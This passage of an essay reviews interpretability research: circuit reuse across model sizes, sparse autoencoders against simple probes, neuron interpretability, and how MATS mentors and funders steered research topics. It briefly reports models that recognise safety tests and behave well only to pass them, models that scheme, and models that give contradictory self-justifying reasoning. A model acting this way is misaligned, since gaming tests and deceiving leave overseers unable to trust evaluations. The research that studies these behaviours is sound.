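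The components varied more than the algorithm did. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate token heads, so it relies on induction heads to detect the repeated name. Some heads in GPT-2 small lower the score of the correct name, while similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the wrong one. The function of individual heads also changed during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began copying names after about 4 billion tokens of text and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model could still do the task because other heads took over. Anyone who wanted to monitor a particular head would have to find it again in each model, and possibly again after more training.

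Larger models also tended to have circuits with more parts. The correlation between model size and number of parts was 0.72 for the names task and 0.9 for the task of choosing a possible end year for a war. So a larger model may need a longer explanation, even for a task that a small model can already do.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can carry over from small models to large ones, at least for simple tasks. Tigges and colleagues chose all four of their tasks partly because small models could do them, and they thought it very possible that trends would differ on harder tasks, which may have many more solutions. They also studied only one family of models and left its two largest, with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, out of the circuit analysis because of the computing power required.

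### Heads that serve more than one task

A circuit is also more valuable if its heads are also used in other tasks. If every task had its own circuit, explaining them one at a time would leave researchers with a description as complicated as the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether heads are reused in a task that looks quite different from the names task. The prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter on a table, and the model has to name the pencil's color.

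GPT-2 small does poorly at the color task, so the researchers used GPT-2 Medium, which has about 355 million parameters. They first confirmed that it also has the names circuit, then found the most important heads for the color task. Of 32 heads, 25 (78%) served in both circuits. Both circuits use the same heads to detect a repeated word and the same heads to copy the answer. Between these steps, the names circuit steers the copying heads away from one name, while the color circuit steers them toward one object.

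GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colors in the prompt but picked the right one only 49.6% of the time. The heads that suppress the wrong name in the names task were active here too, but they spread their signal over all the colors. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%. Later heads also changed as the researchers expected from the names circuit. Merullo and colleagues presented this as a proof of concept. It is a better test of an explanation than showing that the circuit reproduces the model's usual answers, because they predicted the effect of a new intervention.

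The overlap is partly due to the choice of tasks, since both tasks require the model to find a matching word and copy something. Merullo and colleagues note that the circuit for choosing an end year shares essentially nothing with the names circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) sensibly concludes that researchers should not assume either that circuits will be reused in a new setting or that they won't.

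### A circuit that small models don't have

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a large model directly in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. The team, which included Nanda, worked at Google DeepMind and had access to Chinchilla, a private language model with 70 billion parameters, more than 500 times as many as GPT-2 small.

They studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To answer, a model has to know which answer is right and also give the letter next to it. The team scored three sizes of the model on the letter and, separately, on the text of the answer. Guessing would give 25%:

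| Model size | Correct by letter | Correct by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The middle-sized model has some of the relevant knowledge but can't connect it to an answer letter. Nobody could have found this circuit by studying that model or the smaller one. The researchers thought both models probably lacked the ability just because multiple-choice questions were rare in the training text. Even if they were right, the result shows a limit of starting with small models, because a researcher can't reverse engineer an ability that the model lacks.

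Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 layers of neurons. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each of these adds directly to the score of the right letter. They found that 45 of them, 32 heads and 13 layers of neurons, made up 80% of the positive total. The team then recorded the activations of these 45 on one question and patched them into a run on a second question with a different right letter. Patching these alone moved most of the model's preference to the first question's letter. The most interesting heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it.

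Activation patching and the other standard techniques worked on a large model without much change. The team had more trouble explaining what information the attention heads use. A head's attention to each earlier position depends on how well a query, which encodes the information to be found, matches the key at that position. In the copying heads, the researchers could compress queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance. The keys for A, B, C and D lay at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the team guessed that the heads were attending to "the nth item in a list."

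The heads apparently use general information about position in a list along with something specific to the letters ABCD. When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Changing the punctuation between the answers made no real difference.

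The researchers had no satisfying explanation for why the two parts with the largest direct effect on the answer mattered much less when patched. They called their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory" and the work labor intensive. They had also chosen the six subjects Chinchilla was especially good at, and they explained mainly the last stages of the process. They set aside how the model knows which answer is right, which is probably the important question for someone who wants to know whether a model is hiding something.

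### Running a method and getting something from it

Researchers also tried sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on larger models after the two papers of 2023. Anthropic researchers acknowledged that the earlier results, from small models, left open whether the method would work on large ones, where it might fail for practical or more fundamental reasons. They trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet to find out.

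That settled whether the method could run at that size, but not whether it is useful there. Its usefulness depends on what else a researcher could have done. If another method needs fewer resources and does the same job as well, a dictionary of readable features may still be interesting, but it hasn't helped anyone do that job.

Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). The baseline was a probe that used logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on a model's raw activations. The SAE probes used a small number of SAE features instead. If those features are the concepts the model uses, a classifier built on them should need fewer examples and be harder to mislead. The researchers therefore tested the probes with few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data.

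On average, the SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in each of these conditions. The averages cover very different datasets. On one, every probe scored between 0.99 and 1.00, which left little room for improvement, while on another the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.86. SAE probes did win on some datasets, so they might still be useful alongside other probes. The team tested this and found that no combination including SAE probes consistently beat a combination of ordinary probes alone. Simple methods also gave similar results to SAEs in exposing misleading correlations and badly labeled data, which had seemed to be a strength of SAEs.

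Kantamneni and Engels did this work at MATS, with Nanda as their mentor. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they wrote that SAEs tended to look promising at first, but the advantage disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted SAEs to do better, and they could have published a much more positive paper if they had stopped at their earlier, more favorable results. The project shows that short programs can produce carefully tested negative results as well as easy successes.

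Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a problem closer to what a company needs. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompts the detector had not seen in training. Linear probes did better than SAEs and require little compute. The team cited this result and parallel work when it decided to put less effort into basic research on SAEs. Nanda was again a coauthor, so the two negative results aren't fully independent. But his earlier enthusiasm for SAEs makes it less likely that he was looking for a reason to dismiss them.

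Both tests favor probes in one respect, since they supply the labeled examples a probe needs, which requires the researcher to already know what to look for. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, as in Anthropic's hidden-goal contest. Kantamneni and colleagues also did not rule out that SAEs could help with other tasks.

Steering vectors have a better record by this standard. The method went from a small maze network to models with 70 billion or more parameters. Its results are also easier to judge, because researchers can check whether the model's behavior changes as intended.

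SAEs are harder to judge partly because a common measure of their quality may mean different things at different model sizes. The measure is how much worse a model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction of its activations. Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the same loss of accuracy probably reflects much more damage in a large model. Destroying 95% of the circuits in GPT-2 might change its output considerably, while in GPT-4 the remaining 5% might still be enough to predict most common words. This is a thought experiment, but if he is right, an SAE could score equally well on both models while missing far more of the larger one.

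### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested a huge number of spots in the scan without correcting for the number of tests, and it found some that seemed to respond.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that saliency maps, probes, SAEs and even causal interventions can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Adebayo's team found an early case in 2018 when testing saliency maps. SAEs may do this because text has many properties that each occur rarely, and a random network preserves much of that structure. The readable features an SAE finds may then reflect the text more than what the network learned.

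Large models have more components that can pass a test by chance. Suppose a researcher tests every attention head and accepts any effect that chance would produce one time in twenty. Even if no head matters, about 7 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would pass, and about 256 of Chinchilla's 5,120. Circuit researchers usually rank heads by effect size and test the top ones with further interventions, so their error rate could be much lower. But a method that looks reliable on a small model can still produce many more false leads on a large one.

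Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, report how uncertain it is, and test it against specific alternatives. They also ask whether the usual evidence could ever single out one explanation. Interventions supported a wrong explanation of a card-shuffling network, which is a reason to worry that it could not.

One protection is to test a method on data whose features are known, and SAEs recently did badly on such a test. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the features used to build an artificial dataset. SAEs had done much better in Conjecture's 2022 test on artificial data, so the result must depend heavily on how researchers build the data and the SAE. The early success was therefore weaker support for using SAEs on language models than it seemed.

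### Whether neurons needed untangling

Sparse autoencoders are worth training only if neurons are hard to interpret directly. Bricken's team at Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding." The leading explanation for this was superposition.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread its evidence. He and Olah had found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, part of the image model InceptionV1, a feature for cars seemed to spread into neurons for dogs. The two had assumed that later neurons recovered the car feature from this mixture. Cammarata now says that none of them do, and that he never saw a second example.

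He also retrained InceptionV1 with design improvements that have since become standard, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. A smaller version might have one neuron for cars where a larger one had several for different kinds of car, but it didn't combine cars and dogs in one neuron.

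Anthropic's toy model gave reason to expect a different result, because it packed unrelated features together when it lacked room to keep them separate. But in the main experiments all the features were unrelated, so the network couldn't save space by merging similar ones. Real images contain many similar things. The toy model correctly showed what a network does when its features are unrelated and rare, but researchers may have been too quick to assume that real features are like that.

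Estimates of how interpretable neurons are changed just as much for language models. In 2023, Anthropic's raters gave the median neuron in their one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI the same year could interpret about 1.7% of neurons. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, have one main job if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. What counts as one job is partly subjective. He describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He counts this as one job that grew, though a stricter judge might count two. He warns against taking the percentages as precise.

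A project from the Anthropic Fellows Program supports part of this. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters makes the model more likely to write "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated kinds of prompts, some about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and others about the author of a Gospel. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, and that facts are spread over many neurons whose individual roles can still be interpreted.

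Goodfire tested the idea in more detail on a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen groups, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. AI agents then wrote descriptions of neurons, and another model used them to distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because most random text is unrelated to any given neuron. In a harder test, a model simulated a neuron's activations from its description, and the simulated activations repaired 73% of the damage from removing the neuron. The team still found some neurons with unrelated functions.

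Curt Tigges, the first author, had also led the study of circuits in Pythia. A reply to the new paper raises the question of size again. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that Goodfire's figures on how few neurons matter all came from one model. The reply tested 23 open models and asked how many neurons each has to keep, per token, to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. These are the results for models that use all their neurons on every token:

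| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the largest Gemma model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number a researcher would have to explain still rises about twentyfold. Even if each neuron were perfectly readable, the whole model would still be very hard to understand. The reply includes no test of the claim that 90% of neurons have one main job, but a study is planned.

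Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. This would let researchers study circuits without training an SAE.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap gave neurons the test that SAEs had failed, choosing neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples, which was roughly the same result as for SAEs. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods and needed no training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in retrained models.

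If Cammarata is right, this is the clearest case of an early finding that misled people about later models. Researchers concluded from a few old or very small networks that neurons were hopeless to interpret, then spent years building tools to work around them. But the networks' size may have had little to do with that conclusion. Cammarata blames the old image model's design and the weak tools of the time, and his own image models were readable even when small. Someone who had studied only large models in 2020 with the same tools might have concluded the same thing.

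Evidence about neurons also doesn't settle everything about superposition, because the lists of numbers that pass between a model's layers have no neurons of their own. GPT-2 small has to tell roughly 50,000 tokens apart with 768 numbers, so the directions for those tokens have to overlap somewhat. It is also unclear how far the new results apply to the leading models. testingthewaters (2026) praised Goodfire's work in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but noted that nobody outside the AI companies can check it on their secret designs, though at least some of it probably carries over.

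### A toy model that did less than it seemed

In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues published a toy model that seemed to compute with many features packed into a few numbers, rather than just store them. It had to apply the ReLU function separately to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. Its error was lower than a network would get by handling 50 inputs perfectly and ignoring the rest, so it appeared to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

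*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025) gives a less exciting explanation. The toy model passes its inputs around the neurons through a noisy shortcut, which mixes them slightly. As a result, training rewarded the neurons for matching something like

**y** = ReLU(**x**) + M**x**

Here **x** is the list of inputs, **y** is what the neurons should produce, and M is a table of small numbers included by accident. Because of M, the target for the first output might contain small amounts of the seventh and fortieth inputs. The neurons could lower the error by reproducing this mixture, without computing any extra ReLU functions.

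The researchers tested this by separating the two terms and changing the size of M. The network's advantage grew as M got larger and disappeared when they removed M. They hadn't fully reverse engineered the network, so the "probably" in the title is fair.

This work was done in 2025 by people in two short programs, MARS and SPAR. Jai Bhagat and Sara Molas Medina were the main contributors, and Stefan Heimersheim of Apollo Research supervised them and ran the final experiments. Their result weakens the argument that toy models are good tests because their answers are known, since the supposedly known answer for this one was wrong. It also shows why people like toy models, since a small team could find the suspected cause and delete it, which can rarely be done as cleanly in a language model.

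## Whether programs or their mentors chose the direction

The newcomers who found the flaw in that toy model had an experienced supervisor, as most people in short programs do. If mentors choose the questions, a program mostly gives them more people to work on them, and those who pick and fund the mentors may influence the field more than the deadline does. This complicates the argument that a ten-week program will produce easy research whoever its mentors are, because it leaves time only for easy questions.

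MATS is the best program for checking this because it has published a good deal about how it chooses people and what they work on. It is also large enough to influence the field. After its winter 2023–24 program, MATS compared its roughly 60 fellows with the about 500 researchers in technical AI safety, and warned that supporting too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally steer the field.

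### Mentors first, then fellows

MATS picks its mentors before its fellows. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS expected to have room for 80. MATS calls its process a "chain of trust", in which staff choose advisors, who help choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects.

Twelve advisors, half of whom worked on some kind of interpretability, rated the applicants from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted people who averaged at least 7. It also took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly in case the advisors were biased. Nanda and Sharkey were advisors, but MATS did not count advisors' ratings of their own applications. When a reader objected that outsiders couldn't judge the process without knowing who the advisors were, MATS published ten of the names.

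The fellows' freedom depends on the mentor. Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) reported that about a quarter of MATS's summer 2023 fellows had total creative control over their research direction. Another quarter worked on an assigned project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between.

But even a fellow with total control had applied to a particular mentor and passed that mentor's test. For winter 2023–24, Nanda asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in mechanistic interpretability and show him their progress. He chose the subject, and the test also favored people who make quick progress, so someone who is good at problems that show no results for a year could easily do badly.

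Researchers at AI companies sometimes set the options more directly. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a group of mentors whose fellows start with a session run by Anthropic, where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood and other organizations pitch projects. Fellows can also pitch their own. They get about a week to try projects before they submit their preferences, and whoever pitched a project becomes its main mentor. In another group, which builds cybersecurity benchmarks, the mentors assign the direction and leave the tactics to the fellows.

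MATS has recently taken over some of the screening. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review of applications, and Nanda ran his own process in parallel. Mentors still have a lot of influence, because MATS has them rank the applicants who pass the central stage, then uses both mentors' and applicants' rankings to match them.

The deadline also limits every mentor in MATS's empirical research track, whatever their interests, because MATS wants projects there "scoped to produce concrete artifacts" such as papers or software by the end of the program. In winter 2023–24, far fewer mentors found that the program had advanced their own research agenda than had hoped it would. MATS thought this was mainly because first-time mentors had expected more than ten weeks allows. Others got a great deal out of mentoring, and one said its biggest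 result was the whole line of work on steering vectors, starting with the maze project.

The short format was also a deliberate choice, and it partly reflects what MATS's leaders thought the field needed. Since 2022, MATS has tried to have as many people as it sensibly can working on AI safety in parallel, because its leaders thought very powerful AI might arrive fairly soon. They wrote that slower, more careful research would have seemed wiser if they had expected more time.

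### What funders can influence

MATS has written that the number of fellows it can take depends on its funding, which depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about the mentors. Some of the twelve advisors worked for grantmaking organizations. MATS's donors in 2024 included Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, which also fund individual researchers.

Fellows who want to continue after the main program may need money from the same funders. When MATS chose people for the extension in 2024, it considered whether they had found outside funding, usually from one of these two funders. It treated a grant as an independent judgment of their research. Every fellow also writes a research plan halfway through the program, which MATS had designed around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form. Of the 42 fellows who applied to the fund, 30 received a grant.

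A few funders could therefore affect which mentors MATS supports, how many fellows it takes, and who gets to continue. The fund wasn't very selective, with a success rate of 71%, although some fellows may have avoided topics they expected it to reject. These figures show that funders could have steered topics, but not that any funder asked for more or less interpretability.

### A large change in topics without a change in length

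After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS decided that interpretability took up too much of its research and planned to support fewer mentors in mechanistic interpretability. Its figures from around that time are:

| Cohort | What MATS counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects involving mechanistic interpretability | About 20% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks featuring mechanistic interpretability | 37% |
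| Winter 2023–24 | Talks featuring any interpretability | 52% |
| Winter 2023–24 | Fellows' research on interpretability | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Fellows' research on interpretability, as planned | 35% |
| Winter 2024–25 | Fellows whose mentor was in the interpretability track | 23% |

These measures differ, so small changes mean little. Two fellows can give one talk together, and a fellow with an interpretability mentor may work on something else. The first two rows are fairly comparable, since both cover only mechanistic interpretability and fellows normally presented their final projects. The last three are also reasonably comparable. In those rows, interpretability's share appears to have fallen from about 28 of 63 fellows in winter 2023–24 to 18 of 77 a year later.

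MATS cut back on interpretability mainly by choosing different mentors. For winter 2024–25 it accepted 7 of the 24 mentor applicants in interpretability (29%) and 11 of the 18 in oversight and control (61%), which covers ways to supervise AI systems and limit the harm they can do. Half the advisors worked on interpretability, so evidently either they didn't just vote for their own subject or MATS corrected for it. The interpretability mentors then received slightly more fellows each than the average mentor, which partly offset the cut. MATS describes the change as deliberate.

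MATS roughly halved interpretability's share between the two winters, while the main research phase stayed at ten weeks. The share had grown between summer 2023 and the following winter, when the phase became two weeks longer. This is good evidence that a ten-week program doesn't have to be an interpretability program. Individual mentors can also make a big difference. Nanda alone had ten fellows in winter 2023–24, about a sixth of the cohort and more than a third of those working on interpretability.

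Newcomers' preferences probably contributed to the earlier growth. When MATS planned its summer 2024 cohort, it was limiting interpretability even though this was still the most popular area among both applicants and potential mentors.

None of this shows whether fellows were choosing easier questions. Critics who blame short projects care mostly about which questions people study within interpretability. Someone who moves from studying circuits to testing models for dangerous abilities can also pick an easy question. Later cohorts are harder to compare because MATS now has seven tracks, none of them interpretability.

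### Nanda changes his mind

Nanda's fellows are a more direct test, because he changed his mind about interpretability and kept mentoring. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, a page for prospective fellows, he has become more pessimistic about ambitious reverse engineering since mid-2024. He now does less basic science and more monitoring and "model biology", the study of a model's high-level properties. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, he had already stopped hoping that researchers would fully reverse engineer AI models.

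If project length determined the topics, his fellows should have kept working on similar ones. Their earlier projects included Chughtai's small networks trained to combine permutations and transcoders for models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In 2025, however, Kantamneni and Engels tested whether SAEs were useful by checking whether they beat simple probes.

A project from MATS's winter 2025 cohort, with Nanda and Conmy among its coauthors, moved further from reverse engineering by examining the reasoning that models write out before answering. The researchers asked commercial models questions like "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

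So the work of at least some of Nanda's fellows shifted from toy networks to some of the leading models of the day, while the programs stayed about the same length. The shift matches what he said he wanted. He still used a short test to select people, and the format still rewarded quick progress, though on different questions. In 2025 he asked applicants for about 12 hours of research, then chose most of his final group based on a two-week sprint.

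The comparison has several weaknesses, though:

- These are a few well-known projects, not a sample of everything his fellows did.
- The change wasn't a clean break. In the first half of 2024, his fellows had already found a direction in open chat models that controls whether they refuse requests.
- The contradiction test needs only a model's text, so the fellows could run it on commercial models whose activations they couldn't see. The size of the models grew partly because the method no longer required access to their insides.
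- Better open models have come out, and MATS now gives technical fellows a large computing budget.

Nanda seems to have influenced his fellows' topics, but nobody can tell from these cases how much of the change in model size was due to him.

### A company team sets its own short deadlines

In December 2025, Nanda's team explained its new approach in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* and urged researchers in companies and universities to adopt it. The team gave two main reasons besides its disappointment with ambitious reverse engineering. Models had become much more interesting to study, since some now scheme or recognize when someone is testing them. The team also thought human-level AI could plausibly arrive in two to five years, so it particularly valued work that would be useful by then.

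Its main example came from the usual tests Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior fell unexpectedly to 0% because the model had become better at noticing the tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this with a very incomplete understanding of the model. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

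Google DeepMind's team also regretted how it had spent much of 2024. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of active features, and found better designs by that measure. But nobody knew how much accuracy was enough, or what a small improvement made possible. The team felt it had learned little in six months about whether SAEs could provide an interpretable description of any activation. It learned much more by trying SAEs on practical tasks. This was a well-funded permanent team, so a program deadline can't explain why it spent months improving a number that was easy to measure.

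The team now aims to limit open-ended exploration to two weeks. Researchers then look for a measurable task that would confirm what they have found, and move on if they can't think of one. Two weeks is less time than a MATS fellow has, so researchers evidently can prefer short deadlines even when their employer doesn't impose them. The program may also have influenced its mentors. Nanda has supervised about 60 MATS fellows and may have come to like quick feedback partly because their projects needed it. The team doesn't give this as a reason, but it would be hard to rule out.

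Critics think the new approach could narrow the field again. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 critique, argues that interpretability researchers do extra work to look inside a model, then have to compete with methods that skip this work. The research that survives is whatever did well on the benchmark, whether or not it explained anything. On this view, measurable tasks also lead researchers to study what is easiest to study.

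Another critic, replying to the team's statement, objected to asking in advance how research will make a difference. The critic argued that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would lead to, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. A defender of the team replied that nearly all progress comes from people improving things step by step.

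The team had anticipated part of this criticism. It warned that a lie detector might do well on a benchmark by catching only explicit statements such as "I should lie now", and miss a model that deceives strategically. It also accepts tests of understanding as measurable tasks, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from behaving deceptively. That is a reasonable answer for research that soon produces predictions, but it doesn't help the work the critics want to protect, where an idea may need two years before it predicts anything.

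MATS hasn't made Nanda's view a rule. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview, MATS's co-executive director Ryan Kidd compared the program to an index fund that backs many approaches. Asked whether there was still space for people who want to understand everything inside a model, he said there was plenty. He expected AI systems to do much of the work eventually, so research that would otherwise take decades might take much less time.

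### How to separate the explanations

A study of published papers could provide better evidence than these examples. The closest existing count is probably the NDIF team's survey of the models used in interpretability papers, but it doesn't compare papers by project length or supervisor. MATS's counts cover topics but not model sizes.

A researcher could take a random sample of papers from each year since 2021, divided among fellowships, universities and AI companies. For each paper, they would record the size of the largest model, the months from the project's start to its first public version, the senior researcher and the computing budget. They would also record the type of task, such as tasks with a simple known algorithm or tasks that users care about. Two people should classify the tasks without seeing who wrote the paper.

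Simple averages could mislead. Suppose one mentor likes toy models and takes only ten-week fellows, while another likes large models and supervises only doctoral students. The longer projects will involve larger models even if neither mentor would change anything with more or less time. The study therefore has to compare projects under the same mentor in the same year, for example with

log(model size) = m + β log(months) + γ log(computing budget) + s

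Here m is a separate starting point for each mentor in each year, and s is an adjustment for the setting, such as a company or a university. The number β measures the effect of project length. If β is 0.5, a project four times as long typically uses a model twice as large. If β is close to zero while m varies a lot, mentors matter more than deadlines. If s is large, the employer or its rewards probably matter. The same comparison would work for the type of task, which is closer to what critics of short projects care about.

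People who try hard problems and fail often publish nothing, so published papers are a seriously incomplete record of what people attempted. MATS could use its fellows' research plans instead, which would include projects they later dropped. It could also check whether fellows choose harder questions in the extension, when they have more time with the same mentor. Fellows who continue may differ from those who leave, so it would be best to follow the same fellows through both stages.

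The advisors' ratings offer another test. People who averaged just over 7 usually became mentors, while those just under 7 often didn't. The two groups were probably similar, so if the program amplifies its mentors' choices, research on the first group's topics should grow faster over the next few years than research on the second group's. One round of 87 applicants has too few people with ratings near 7, but MATS could combine several rounds, including summer 2025, when 115 people applied to mentor.

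Any such study would also have to account for AI coding agents. The Cognitive Revolution reports that they are starting to reduce the engineering skill that AI safety research requires. If an experiment that used to take a fellow a week now takes a day, a ten-week project can be more ambitious in 2026 than in 2023. The researcher could compare short and long projects only within the same year, and ask how much of the work the agents did.
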